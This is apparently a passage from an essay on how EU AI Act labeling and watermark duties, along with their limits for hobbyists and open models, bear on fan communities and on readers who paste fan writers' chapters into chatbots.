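The European Union has concentrated on labels. Its AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark their output, for example with a watermark, so that others can identify it as AI-generated. People who publish deepfakes professionally must disclose that the content is artificial, though openly creative or satirical works need only a discreet notice. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

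Marks of this kind could support fandom's customs by giving fans evidence they lack. The staff of an art site that requires AI labels, such as Pixiv, could check a picture for a mark instead of guessing. AO3, which mostly hosts text, would benefit less, because Lloyd and colleagues expect marks to be more reliable in images. The marks also depend on the companies that make the generators, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that people can run and modify open models on their own computers without the developer's oversight.

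The EU's disclosure duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. A fan who posts AI pictures as a hobby can leave them unlabeled without breaking that law, so fans and their sites still have to decide whether she should label them.

Neither law covers the reader who put someone's chapters into ChatGPT. Copyright law might, but few writers would sue a devoted reader over a private chat. The writer can tell her readers that she minds, perhaps in a blanket statement, but that would work only on readers who care what she thinks of them.
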